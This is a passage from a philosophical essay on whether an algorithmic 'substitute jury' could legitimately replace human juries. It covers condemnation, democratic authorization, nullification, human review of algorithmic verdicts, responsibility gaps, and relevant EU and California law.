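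He argues that we may not be losing much, because it is also hard to know how human judges reach their decisions. In one bail study he cites, judges said they had considered each defendant's ties to the community, but their decisions mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Voters also know little about how governments reach decisions, with or without algorithms. He concludes that we should ask whether algocracy improves results.

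This is a strong reply to Danaher's worry about opacity. Juries support it, since most people consider them legitimate even though they give no reasons for their verdicts. Chomanski's evidence that algorithms make better predictions is more open to dispute, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's later review found no consistent winner. But even if his evidence is sound, his cases don't settle who is entitled to decide, because in all of them Oona is queen and chooses to defer to the sage.

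Suppose instead that the sage locks Queen Oona in a tower and issues the same verdicts from the throne. The verdicts are as accurate and mysterious as before, but the sage has clearly done something wrong. Accuracy made it sensible for Oona to hand over her work, but it didn't give the sage a right to take it. The substitute jury is like the trusted sage only if someone with the authority to hand over the jury's work has done so.

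### Whether a machine can convict anyone

The dispute so far has been about who may issue verdicts, which assumes that a machine can issue them. Some people would deny that it can. Certain acts count as the state's only if the right people perform them. If a newspaper prints "We are at war with France", no war has begun, even if the government was about to declare one. Some opponents of private prisons similarly argue that a company can lock a man up but can't punish him on the public's behalf, however well it treats him.

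One can extend this argument to verdicts:

1. A guilty verdict does more than report that someone committed a crime. It condemns him in the community's name.
2. Only someone who can speak for the community can do that.
3. Jurors and officials can speak for the community, because it has given them that role and they can take it up.
4. A machine can't take up a role or speak for anyone. It can only sort defendants into two groups.
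5. So the substitute jury's output isn't a verdict.

The first premise fits R. A. Duff's view that a trial calls a person to account, because on that view a burglar's conviction is a response to him from the people he must answer to. Security camera footage may establish that he climbed through the window, but it is not a reproach for doing so.

If the argument is right, the original comparison was mistaken. In the invented case, the table listed 720 convictions of guilty people by juries and 760 by the machine. But the machine would have convicted no one; it would only have correctly identified 760 guilty people. Convicting the guilty is one of the results courts exist to produce, so one could no longer assume that the machine's results were at least as good. McCarthy argued in a similar way against Weizenbaum, but here the argument helps the machine's critics.

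An obvious reply is that laws already attach serious consequences to events that nobody decides. A person becomes an adult on a certain birthday, and a right to sue can lapse after enough time. In 1969 the United States held a lottery of birthdays to set the order in which it would draft young men. If a statute can make being sent to war depend on a lottery, it can presumably make imprisonment depend on a machine's output.

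These examples show that a statute can give the machine's output legal effects, including a prison sentence, but not that the output condemns anybody. Having your birthday come up in the lottery carried no blame. A better example is automatic excommunication in the Catholic Church, which applies as soon as a person commits one of a few offences, such as physically attacking the pope, and before any judge considers the case. The Church has condemned in advance everyone who commits these offences. A legislature could likewise say that the community condemns everyone who commits burglary, and use the machine only to identify them.

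However, a rule that condemns whoever commits burglary does not condemn the ten innocent people whom the machine would mistakenly send to prison. To include them, the legislature would have to condemn whoever the machine identifies as a burglar, which is a much stranger thing for a community to declare. A jury's verdict needs no such declaration, because twelve people consider one defendant and condemn him themselves, even if they are wrong about him.

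The value of this missing condemnation is also unclear. Condemnation by their neighbours further harms innocent prisoners, and juries condemn four times as many innocent people as the machine imprisons. For guilty defendants, it may matter that the community tells them they did wrong. But the judge could still tell them this at sentencing, so the argument is strongest against a system in which no person ever does.

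### Whether a statute could supply the entitlement

The main difference between the substitute jury and the secret clerk is that the legislature has authorized the jury. If Chomanski's sage may decide once the queen has asked her to, perhaps the machine may decide once the people's representatives authorize it.

Stone and Mittelstadt describe how this could work. A parliament passes laws about who may sell insurance and forbids certain kinds of discrimination, and companies set their premiums within those limits. A legislature could similarly authorize the substitute jury, set the highest rate of wrongful convictions it will allow, and leave the programming to engineers. Citizens would need fair elections, clear proposals to vote on, and ways to challenge what their representatives did, but they wouldn't need to understand the code.

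This answers much of the complaint about entitlement. It also makes the threshold for conviction a public choice. It is hardly one now, because different juries may understand reasonable doubt differently without anyone knowing.

But a vote can't make every procedure acceptable. If a statute required judges to toss coins, we would know who had decided to use coins, but defendants could still complain that the verdict had nothing to do with the evidence. An ordinary statute also can't override a constitution. The United States Constitution guarantees a jury to people accused of serious crimes, so Americans would have to amend it before a statute could remove that guarantee.

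A single vote by the legislature doesn't authorize every later version of the machine. Engineers will want to retrain it as crimes and evidence change. If a new version convicts 8% of innocent defendants instead of 5%, it is no longer the system the legislature authorized. The legislature would have to set limits for new versions and have someone check that each version meets them, or the real power would slowly pass to the engineers.

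Some citizens also have much more political influence than others. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this but conclude that legitimacy comes in degrees, so imperfect democratic authorization is better than none. That seems right, but the imperfection may matter most in criminal courts. Suppose the police arrest members of a poor minority far more often than anyone else. The majority can vote for a machine with a low threshold for conviction, knowing that other people will bear most of its mistakes. A jury drawn from the whole community would at least give members of the minority a chance to help decide some cases.

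A statute that authorizes an algorithm to reach verdicts covers cases in general. If condemning a defendant requires someone to consider her particular case, the statute isn't enough, though officials might meet the requirement by approving the verdicts one at a time.

In Estlund's discussion of Prejuria, juries have authority that no government gave them, so a legislature that abolished them wouldn't simply be taking back a power it had granted. The Prejurians could surely still replace juries with something better, but the example suggests that citizens may have a power to judge one another that is separate from their power to elect a legislature.

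### The power to acquit the guilty

Citizens use this power most openly in nullification, when jurors acquit someone they think is guilty because they believe a conviction would be wrong. In 1670, a London jury refused to convict the Quaker William Penn of unlawful assembly for preaching in the street. The court fined the jurors and jailed those who wouldn't pay, but another court then held that judges may not punish jurors for their verdict. In the 1850s, some juries in the northern United States refused to convict people who had helped others escape slavery. Courts don't normally tell jurors about this power. Jurors have it because nobody can punish them for a verdict and, in American law, the state can't appeal an acquittal.

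A fairly small minority can make a law hard to enforce in this way. Suppose 10% of the public would refuse to convict anyone under a certain law, and a jury of 12 randomly selected people must be unanimous. The chance that at least one of them would refuse is:

1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72

Nearly three in four trials would therefore end without a conviction, unless the other jurors changed the person's mind. If only 1% of the public felt this way, the figure would be 11%. In practice, lawyers can try to keep such people off the jury, and the state can often hold another trial when jurors disagree. But the state would still have to keep finding citizens willing to apply the law.

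The same power protects terrible acquittals. In 1955, an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a 14-year-old black boy, and both men later admitted the killing to a magazine. Nullification lets jurors overrule the law whether their consciences are better than the law or much worse. Someone who thinks only results matter would have to compare the good acquittals with the terrible ones, and nobody has a reliable count of either.

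Nullification is an unusual objection to the substitute jury because legislative authorization makes the problem worse. Jurors' power to nullify is partly a check on the legislature. When legislators replace juries with a machine that follows the law, they remove people who could have refused to apply the laws they enact. An open and fair majority vote would give the machine democratic backing, but a defendant would still lose her protection against the majority.

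The engineers could try to build the protection into the machine. It might predict how many jurors would refuse to convict, and acquit the defendant if the number were high enough. But the legislature would have to permit this, and if it passed a cruel law and expected resistance, it could vote to switch off the prediction the same day. It can't switch off the jurors' power to refuse, because that power doesn't depend on anyone's permission in a particular case. To remove it, the legislature has to abolish the jury, which people are likely to notice.

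The expert panel wouldn't preserve the power very well either. Its members could refuse to convict, but the state trains and pays them, and it may not keep those who often refuse. So this complaint, too, is about losing jurors, whether experts or a machine replace them.

A legislature could get some of both accuracy and nullification. It could keep the jury and let the machine overturn only convictions, so that every acquittal would stand, including those the jurors gave for reasons of conscience. Or it could have the machine decide first and let a group of citizens reject a conviction. The citizens would then have the last word on mercy, provided they examined each conviction rather than simply approving it.

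## What it takes for people to make an algorithm's decision their own

If citizens could reject an algorithm's guilty verdicts, they would have some claim to call the ones they let stand their own. That claim would be weak if they approved every verdict without reading it, and much stronger if they examined each one, believed it was right and could defend it to the person convicted.

### What adoption requires

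To make an algorithm's decision their own, people must have authority over it, accept its grounds and be ready to answer for it. Suppose a reviewer must approve the substitute jury's verdicts before they take effect, and the machine has convicted the woman whose fingerprints lay on top of the June paint. The reviewer has authority over this verdict only if she can reject it without losing her job. She accepts its grounds if she studies the evidence and concludes that the woman touched the frame after the owner painted it, and broke in. She is ready to answer for the verdict if she is willing to explain that conclusion to the woman or an appeal court, and to accept criticism if she was careless.

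A person does not make an algorithm's decision their own just by signing it, because they can sign it without reading it. In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, Meliniotis (2026) describes how this could happen to an adjudicator of construction disputes. With hundreds of pages to read and little time, the adjudicator lets an AI system pick out the issues and draft the decision. Meliniotis warns that after enough cases like this, the adjudicator becomes the editor of the decisions rather than their author, and may end up as a "mere publisher".

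Deferring to the machine is harder to tell apart from adopting its verdict. The reviewer may sincerely think, "This machine is right 95% of the time, so I accept what it says." That is a sensible reason to rely on the machine, but it is the same reason in every case. If the woman asks why the court convicted her, the reviewer can say only that the machine found her guilty and is usually right. The reviewer has adopted the practice of relying on the machine, but not this particular verdict.

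Ferreira's *Inscrutable processes* similarly distinguishes knowing conformity from mere conformity. One child stays away from a hot stove because she understands that it will burn her, and another because her parents told her to. Both avoid being burned, but the obedient child can't tell when the instruction has stopped making sense, just as a reviewer who only defers to an algorithm can't tell when its verdict is wrong.

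People can't be required to check everything themselves before an algorithm's decision counts as their own. Jurors who believe a fingerprint expert usually couldn't match the prints themselves, but they still decide what the match proves. A reviewer could rely on an algorithm in the same way for part of a case, as long as she judges for herself whether the evidence proves guilt.

People don't make an algorithm's decisions their own just by approving the algorithm in advance. Someone who tells his bank to pay every bill that arrives hasn't agreed that the plumber charged him the right amount.

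Finally, people might agree with a decision if they thought about it for long enough. Perhaps every juror who would have acquitted the woman would change their mind after studying the evidence for a month. That would count in the verdict's favour, but nobody would yet have adopted it.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, use a related idea to judge whole systems. They argue that a system wrongs people if it governs them in ways they could not reasonably endorse, and their main example is the model that Washington, D.C., used to rate and fire teachers. Suppose two teachers get poor scores, one because she assigned the wrong work and the other because her classroom has no air conditioning. The second teacher could not reasonably endorse a system that fires her because her classroom is hot. The substitute jury might pass this test, since it convicts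 people for what they did and makes fewer mistakes than juries. But even if everyone could reasonably endorse a system, it may still produce individual verdicts that no one has endorsed.

### The secret swap without the lie

The clerk who replaces the jury's slip with the machine's deceives the jurors and leaves the court with a verdict that nobody with authority has adopted. We can separate these faults by removing one at a time.

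To remove the deception, suppose a public statute has jurors hear each case and vote, but requires the court to use the machine's verdict whatever they decide. In 930 of the 1,000 cases, the jurors agree with the machine for their own reasons and could defend the verdict to the defendant. They still haven't adopted it, because they have no authority over it: the court would have announced the same verdict if all twelve had voted the other way.

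Now suppose the clerk doesn't touch the jury's slip. Instead, she copies out the machine's reasoning and leaves it in the jury room as if an earlier juror had written it. The jurors read the point about the paint, check it against the photographs, find it convincing and vote to convict. They have adopted this verdict even though the clerk lied to them about where the reasoning came from.

| | Does the clerk deceive the jurors? | Do the jurors adopt the verdict? |
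|---|---|---|
| Secret swap | Yes | No |
| Openly announced swap | No | No |
| Secret notes | Yes | Yes |

The clerk with the notes has still done something wrong. The jurors can complain, and so can the defendant, because her lawyer had no chance to answer the notes. A person deciding a dispute may not phone an old friend for an opinion without telling the parties, and Meliniotis thinks the same rule should apply to consulting an AI.

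People can also adopt a decision after it has been made, though this doesn't undo any deception involved. Suppose the court discovers the secret swap and calls the jurors back. In 930 cases they can say, "That is what we decided, and we stand by it." In the other 70, the court can show them the machine's reasons, and some may be persuaded. The verdicts they accept become theirs from then on, but they were still lied to. Someone who would still be angry about those verdicts is probably angry about the lie.

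### Blind deference

Courts punish people in the name of all citizens, most of whom never see the evidence. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to arrangements that expect citizens to defer blindly to other people's political decisions. On her view, people govern themselves only if they can see the laws they live under as laws they could endorse. They can't do this if they must accept whatever someone else decides and can't require that it be justified by reasons they share. The objection holds even if the decision-makers know more, because citizens who blindly obey wise rulers still aren't governing themselves.

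People can defer to others without doing so blindly. A voter who leaves the details of a tax law to her representative can still ask for an explanation, join a campaign against the law and vote for someone else. She has none of these options when she must accept the output of a secret algorithm.

Lafont has laws in mind, but her objection seems to apply to verdicts too. It is also a problem for human juries. She applies it to assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, whose members may change their minds as they study a question. Other citizens haven't gone through that process, so they have no particular reason to think they would agree with the result. Jurors likewise hear evidence that few others hear, and they give no reasons for their verdict. If the substitute jury published its reasons and let lawyers rerun a case with one fact changed, the public would have to take less on trust than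 it does now.

Ferreira defends some deference of this kind. We follow medical advice that we couldn't assess without years of training, which he calls a division of deliberative labour. He likens this to what the legal scholar Yoav Dotan calls "avoidance deference", in which a court accepts another body's decision without engaging with its reasoning, perhaps because it doubts its own expertise. Ferreira concludes that guidance can be worth following even if we don't understand it.

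This is a good defence of following the guidance, but Lafont's question is whether the decision is ours. One of Ferreira's own examples counts against him. He says that a clique of party officials who depose a head of government take part in society's political deliberation as fully as anyone else. Citizens may have to live with the clique's decision, but few would call it their own. Ferreira also assumes that the process gets good results. He thinks results are the only way to judge a process we can't understand, but courts can rarely check the results of trials.

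To meet Lafont's objection, citizens need ways to examine verdicts, contest them and change the system, but they don't need to adopt every verdict as their own. A defendant who wants somebody to stand behind *her* conviction is asking for more, and a human reviewer is the obvious way to provide it.

### The reviewer's dilemma

Suppose the reviewer sits through all 1,000 trials and, on her own, would make the same mistakes that juries make. The machine is wrong only in cases where she would be too, so they disagree in 70 cases, and the machine is right in all 70.

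If she adopts only the verdicts she would have reached herself, she rejects the machine's verdict in all 70 cases where they disagree. The court then makes 120 mistakes, as it did before it paid for the machine. If she adopts every verdict, the court makes only 50 mistakes, but she contributes nothing, because she would have approved any verdict the machine produced. If she overrides a random half of the 70 disagreements, the court makes 85 mistakes.

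This version is unfair to the reviewer, since the machine never makes a mistake that she could catch. So let the errors differ. Suppose both are wrong in 30 cases, the machine alone is wrong in 20, and the reviewer alone would be wrong in 90. The machine still makes 50 mistakes and she would still make 120, but they now disagree in 110 cases. If *q* is the share of those disagreements in which she ends up on the right side, then:

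wrong verdicts = 30 + 110 × (1 − *q*)

This falls below 50 only if *q* is more than 90/110, or about 82%.

| What the reviewer does in the 110 disagreements | Share she gets right | Wrong verdicts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own view | 18% | 120 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 85 |
| Judges fairly well | 70% | 63 |
| Always sides with the machine | 82% | 50 |
| Judges very well | 90% | 41 |
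| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 30 |

A reviewer who picks the right side 70% of the time does far better than chance but still makes the court less accurate than the machine alone.

She can meet the 82% target by accepting the machine's verdict in every disagreement, and she beats it if more than half of her overrides are right. If she overrides 15 verdicts and is right about ten of them, the total number of errors falls from 50 to 45. But the machine is wrong in only 20 of the 110 disagreements, so an override chosen at random has an 18% chance of being right. She needs some way of telling which verdicts are wrong.

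The dilemma also assumes that the reviewer's first opinion is fixed, so that she must either insist on it or give it up, but people can change their minds for good reasons. She may at first believe the woman's story about repairing the window. Then she reads the machine's explanation and checks the date of the paint, which she had missed. She now adopts a verdict she would not have reached alone. In the best case, good explanations persuade her in the 90 cases where the machine is right, and she keeps her own view in the 20 where it is wrong. Every verdict is then her own, and the court makes only 30 mistakes.

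To make an algorithm's verdict their own, a reviewer has to know the evidence about as well as a juror would. A reviewer who works 1,600 hours a year and handles 1,000 verdicts has just over an hour and a half for each. Proper review could use up everything the court saved by doing without a jury.

It also works only if good explanations persuade her and bad ones don't. If she finds the machine equally convincing when it is wrong, the court makes the same 50 mistakes it would make without her, and she sincerely believes that all 50 decisions are correct.

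A court could reduce the work by asking reviewers to adopt only the convictions. Few defendants would complain that no human had adopted their acquittal, though a victim might.

### How real reviewers behave

Governments have often assumed that people can oversee algorithms reliably. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies on human oversight of these algorithms, 20 of which restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. He found that the vast majority of the research suggested people could not reliably do what the policies expected of them. He also argued that the policies made things worse, because a human reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look safe.

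Green wrote his review before language models could argue for a verdict in fluent prose, so it is better evidence about people who receive a risk score than about people who receive an explanation. A more recent review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges often override risk tools. Those overrides may not be good decisions, though, and in the invented case a reviewer who overrode at random did considerable damage.

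Huq makes a related case against appeals to a human in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. He cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which found that letting people revise the output of even a simple statistical tool tends to add mistakes. He also worries about who would appeal. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final exams because of the pandemic and estimated students' grades partly from past data. If students could have appealed to a person, wealthy families would have been more likely to do so, including those whose children deserved their low grades. Some of those appeals would have succeeded, which could have made the grades as a whole less accurate and less fair. Huq would rather have auditors examine the system on everyone's behalf.

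One of Huq's own examples fits this argument badly. Between 2013 and 2015, a system called MiDAS flagged 40,195 unemployment claims in Michigan as fraudulent, and about 85% of those flags, roughly 34,000, were false. When officials worked with the system, about 44% of the accusations were false. Huq is too harsh when he says this is not much better than flipping a coin. If one claim in 20 were fraudulent, accusations made by coin toss would be false 95% of the time. The officials may have handled different kinds of claims, so the figures don't prove that human review reduced the errors, but they suggest that it may be worth much more when the machine is bad than when it is good.

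Criminal courts could also address the worry about wealth more simply, by automatically reviewing every conviction and paying for the defendant's lawyer. An audit may reduce wrongful convictions next year, but someone still has to review the case of the woman who is in prison now.

Reviewers would presumably do better with explanations of the machine's verdicts, but explanations might also lead them to accept bad ones. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without outside influence. The others heard answers that, in 12 of the dilemmas, went against what most people in Russia would say. One group heard them from six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call. Another heard them from a synthetic voice, and a third heard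 the same voice add a sentence or two of philosophical justification. Participants in these last two groups believed the voice was an AI system, but it was a researcher playing recordings.

Venerina and colleagues report that AI answers without reasons influenced people least, while the AI that gave reasons influenced them about as much as the six actors did. In the group with the actors, 56% of the answers people spoke aloud differed from those they wrote down privately, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons. Venerina and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that this AI had really changed people's minds. Some people who saw the AI's reasons told interviewers that the decision had been their own, though one of them admitted that the AI had given "something of a hint".

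The study is weaker than this makes it sound. With about 40 people in each group, failing to find a difference between the AI and the actors doesn't show that their influence was equal. People also have little reason to hide their real opinion from a machine, and the private and spoken answers matched just as closely in the group that mostly ignored the AI. The interview quotations illustrate the feeling of ownership but can't show how common it was. It is also puzzling that Venerina and colleagues say their main measure was how far people's answers were from the control group's, yet treat a small distance as a sign that people had followed the AI.

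Still, a person could plausibly adopt a machine's bad reasoning and feel that it was her own. So a court shouldn't rely on reviewers' feelings to tell whether they have made an algorithm's verdicts their own. It could test them with staged cases, each with a wrong verdict and a fluent explanation. If a reviewer approves 18 out of 20, her approval of real verdicts is very weak evidence that she has made them her own, however sincere she is.

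### Who answers when nobody has adopted the verdict

If no one adopts a wrongful conviction, it may be hard to find anyone responsible for it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition: a gap exists when something that can act but can't be responsible does a thing that a normal person would have been fully responsible for doing, and nobody else is fully responsible for it.

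Some philosophers doubt that these gaps in responsibility exist. A drunk driver may have no control over his car when it crashes, but we blame him because he chose to drink. We might similarly trace a machine's mistakes back to the people who chose to use it. This works well if they ignored warnings about the machine, but less well if they tested it carefully and it convicts an innocent woman for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

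Most writers on responsibility gaps want to avoid them. Mainz and colleagues argue that there is at least some reason to welcome them:

1. It is bad for a person to be responsible for wronging someone.
2. If people make a large number of important decisions, some of them will wrong someone.
3. If a machine makes the same mistakes and there is a responsibility gap, nobody is responsible for those wrongs.
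4. So there is one respect in which it is better for the machine to decide.

Mainz and colleagues imagine a government choosing between officials and an equally accurate machine to decide who gets financial aid. An official who wrongly refuses a poor applicant harms the applicant, but he may also suffer blame and guilt. In their view, being responsible for the wrong is bad for the official even without those effects. Suppose your daughter and another girl have injured each other in a fight. One attacked and the other defended herself, but nobody will ever find out who attacked. You would still hope that your daughter wasn't the attacker, although it will make no difference to what happens to her.

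In the invented case, juries convict 40 innocent people in every 1,000 trials, so 480 jurors take part in a wrongful conviction, which using a machine would spare them. But a juror who carefully weighed misleading evidence has made a mistake, and it seems too strong to say she did wrong. The argument applies better to careless or prejudiced jurors, who are also the ones a wrongly convicted man has most reason to want to hold responsible. Mainz and colleagues accept that other reasons may outweigh theirs, such as the need to compensate victims and prevent further mistakes.

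Their argument also counts against token human review. If responsibility for wrongdoing is a burden, it is unfair to place it on a reviewer who has an hour and a half per verdict and little chance of catching errors.

People can also use a machine to hide responsibility that is really theirs. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering. In their example, a business owner wants to replace her older employees with cheaper contractors. She hires a consultant who she knows will recommend it, and then tells the employees that she is following the report. In general, someone launders her agency when:

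1. She has authority over an action, both legally and in practice.
2. She gives another person, process or thing practical authority over it.
3. She presents its conclusions as having some morally relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. She thereby obscures her own authority.

Rubel and colleagues think that the Houston school district laundered its decisions when it fired teachers on the basis of EVAAS, a system it praised as rigorous and reliable. Even if EVAAS measured students' progress accurately, that wouldn't show how far each teacher was responsible for the progress. A true claim about a system can therefore help to launder a decision, just as a false one can.

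A minister could launder her agency through the substitute jury by quietly lowering the threshold for conviction and telling the public that a neutral machine had decided every case. If she published the threshold and defended it, she would not be laundering her agency, though nobody would yet have adopted the individual verdicts. A human reviewer doesn't necessarily prevent laundering and may even make it easier. When a conviction turns out to be wrong, the minister can blame the reviewer, and the reviewer can blame the machine. Green warns that policies requiring human oversight let agencies and vendors shift the blame onto junior staff.

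Rubel and colleagues are more optimistic about the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling on risk scores, because a judge who must also give independent grounds can't as easily use the score to avoid responsibility. But a judge who has been swayed by a score can usually find other factors to list. The supreme court also said that the trial judge in that case had given the score little or no weight, in which case he seems not to have needed it.

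### Where the law draws the line

Much of the law depends only on whether a human took part in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents or a contract makes the automated decision necessary. If "solely" meant that no human took part at all, an employer or a bank could avoid the rule by having someone click "approve".

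The German credit agency SCHUFA gave a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA said that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This is closer to a test of whether anyone adopted the decision, because it depends on how much the human relied on the machine as well as whether a human was involved. It still doesn't require the lender's staff to understand or believe the reasons for a refusal.

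The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped that change. The Council approved its negotiating position in October 2026, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the European Parliament had not yet adopted one. The existing article applies until the two agree on a new text.

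The EU's AI Act comes closer to describing a competent reviewer. It classifies systems that help judges interpret facts and apply the law as high-risk, and says that humans must still make the final decision. Under Article 14, the makers of such systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on them too much, and override them. These conditions allow reviewers to make a decision their own but don't ensure that they do, since a reviewer who can override a verdict may not read it. The duties also don't apply yet. According to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026), the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems.

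California has gone further in specifying what the human must do. Its governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a term the Act doesn't define, a human must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the system's output if the human fails to corroborate the decision or finds the output misleading.

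The human may corroborate the decision with the same data the system used, which could make the check almost worthless. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a worker because her scanner recorded no activity for 40 minutes a day. Her manager opens the scanner log, sees the same gaps and confirms the recommendation. If he had asked her colleagues, he would have learned that the scanner's battery kept failing. The Act allows him to interview witnesses but doesn't require it. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, an earlier version would have required an independent investigation.

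The Act makes it easier to find someone to question. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that the employer must tell the worker that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the result, and must name a contact for more information. The contact need not be the person who corroborated the result.

### Arbitrators, and machines that the parties choose

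Businesses often agree to have a private arbitrator settle their disputes, and courts will usually enforce the result. The American Arbitration Association now offers what it calls an AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. As Meliniotis describes it, the parties submit their claims and evidence and confirm that the system has summarized them correctly. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues it.

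Whether the arbitrator adopts the award depends on what happens in that last step. Meliniotis fears that by then it will often be too late, because a system that has summarized the case has already selected what looks important, and first impressions are hard to change. He would let AI do clerical work and help word conclusions the arbitrator has already reached, but not summarize the arguments, identify the issues or weigh the evidence. He regards AI assistance with those last three tasks as a greater threat than full automation, because people who let a machine do most of their judging will find it hard to explain why it shouldn't do the rest.

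Meliniotis's rule is stricter than his reason for it requires. He says that a machine's output deserves enforcement only if a person has "adopted and owned" it. An arbitrator who reads all the documents, tests the draft and comes to agree with it has done this, even if she didn't write a word. American judges often sign opinions that their clerks drafted, and most people still consider the rulings the judges' own. The stricter rule may be a wise precaution if arbitrators won't check drafts properly, but Meliniotis offers no data on whether they will.

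Suppose instead that two companies agree to accept a fully autonomous system's decision, and the loser refuses to pay. No reported English case covers this, but Meliniotis thinks the courts would probably side with the loser. The law treats an arbitrator's authority as personal, so the system couldn't be an arbitrator. Courts also enforce the decisions of experts the parties appoint, but in every reported case those experts have been people. The winner's best argument is that the agreement is just a contract. Companies often agree to pay interest at a rate tied to the Bank of England's base rate, and nobody needs to adopt the base rate for that agreement to bind them. Meliniotis replies that the base rate is a fact anyone can look up, while the system has to weigh rival arguments and decide who is right.

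In the English courts' online money claims service, an algorithm sets the instalments when someone admits a debt but asks for time to pay. A judge looks at them only if one of the parties objects. Setting instalments is a much smaller decision than deciding who owes what, but the arrangement suggests that people may not need anyone to adopt a minor decision, provided they can get a human to look at it.

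Meliniotis would enforce one kind of agreement based on a machine's decision. If the companies read the system's output and *then* agree to settle on those terms, the settlement binds them like any other. Companies that go to a human arbitrator also promise in advance to accept a decision they haven't seen, but the arbitrator adopts the decision when she makes it. So on his view, someone has to adopt the decision once it exists, and the parties can do this themselves.

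Two companies that wanted a quick, cheap answer and understood the risks could fairly ask whom their original agreement would have wronged. Meliniotis would say that courts shouldn't use the state's power to enforce a decision that no person can answer for. That reason is stronger in a criminal court, where the defendant has agreed to nothing and may go to prison.

A defendant could still adopt the machine's verdict after seeing it. If the woman with the fingerprints reads the explanation and says, "Yes, I did it", she accepts the verdict on better grounds than any juror could have. This is close to pleading guilty, and innocent people may do it for the same reasons. Everyone knows that only one in 77 of the machine's convictions is wrong. If the court offers a shorter sentence to people who accept the machine's verdict, an innocent woman may accept it because she thinks no one will believe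 her.

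## What people object to when asked, and what that shows

Much of the case against the substitute jury rests on guesses about what defendants and other citizens would object to. Researchers have tested some of these guesses by asking people to rate the fairness of a decision in a short invented story. In one version a human decides, and in another an algorithm does. If the versions are otherwise identical and similar groups read them, the difference in ratings shows how much the decision-maker matters to people.

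Such an experiment bears on the substitute jury only if the outcomes are equal, which is hard to arrange. A researcher can easily have the judge and the algorithm both refuse someone bail, but a participant may still suspect that only the judge got it right. If she rates the algorithm lower for that reason, her objection is about outcomes, and good evidence of accuracy would answer it.

### Human judges and robot judges

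Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, came closest to testing the jury case. In September 2020 they told 1,710 Americans about an invented man, John Smith. Depending on the version, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a light sentence after a bank teller has a fatal heart attack while he robs her. He loses in every version. The stories present both the human and the algorithmic decision-maker as highly competent. In the bail story, each can predict "to a very high degree of accuracy" whether a defendant will flee or reoffend.

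Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and on average they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower. A second study, in March 2021, gave 5,086 people only the bail story and found a gap of 0.58 points. That is roughly a third of a standard deviation, so individual ratings differed from each other much more than the two averages did.

Chen and colleagues also varied whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could understand how the decision came about. In the understandable version, a flowchart showed how much each factor mattered. A hearing before the algorithm meant speaking to a computer that transcribed John's words. These average ratings follow from the figures they report for the second study:

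| | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Decision hard to understand | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Decision easy to understand | 4.94 | 4.32 |

Overall, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and an understandable decision raised them by 0.30. Together these equal the gap between human and algorithmic judges, so participants saw an algorithm that offered both as about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. Participants still rated a human judge who offered both as fairer than an algorithm that did, because the hearing and the understandable decision raised the human's ratings at least as much.

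A jury hears the defendant but doesn't explain its verdict. If a substitute jury heard the defendant and explained its verdict, the explanation would be its only advantage, and about half the gap would remain, based on these figures. The averages may also understate how much hearings matter, since about a fifth of participants couldn't correctly recall whether John had one.

The stories kept the decision the same, but when Chen and colleagues asked how often each decision-maker was right, participants thought the algorithm was right less often. The researchers then used a statistical technique called mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap different beliefs accounted for. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29%, and beliefs about whether the decision-maker considered all the relevant facts for 27%. Beliefs about whether it understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs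 about whether John felt he had a good chance to speak for only 2%.

Chen and colleagues infer that human judges may have no fairness advantage that machines can't match, but the estimate is too uncertain to support much confidence in that. People may want a judge to consider every fact because this prevents mistakes, or because they think the person being judged deserves a full hearing whatever the result, and the 27% could reflect either reason. The method also assumes that beliefs about accuracy shape ratings of fairness. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge may rate it low on every question, in which case the dislike would explain the low accuracy rating rather than result from it.

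### How much human involvement people want

In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) compared four arrangements. They recruited 1,598 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Nearly two-thirds were men and most had degrees, so the sample didn't represent the country. Each person read about one arrangement in three settings: police searches for weapons, school admissions and the placement of refugees. The descriptions included no outcomes.

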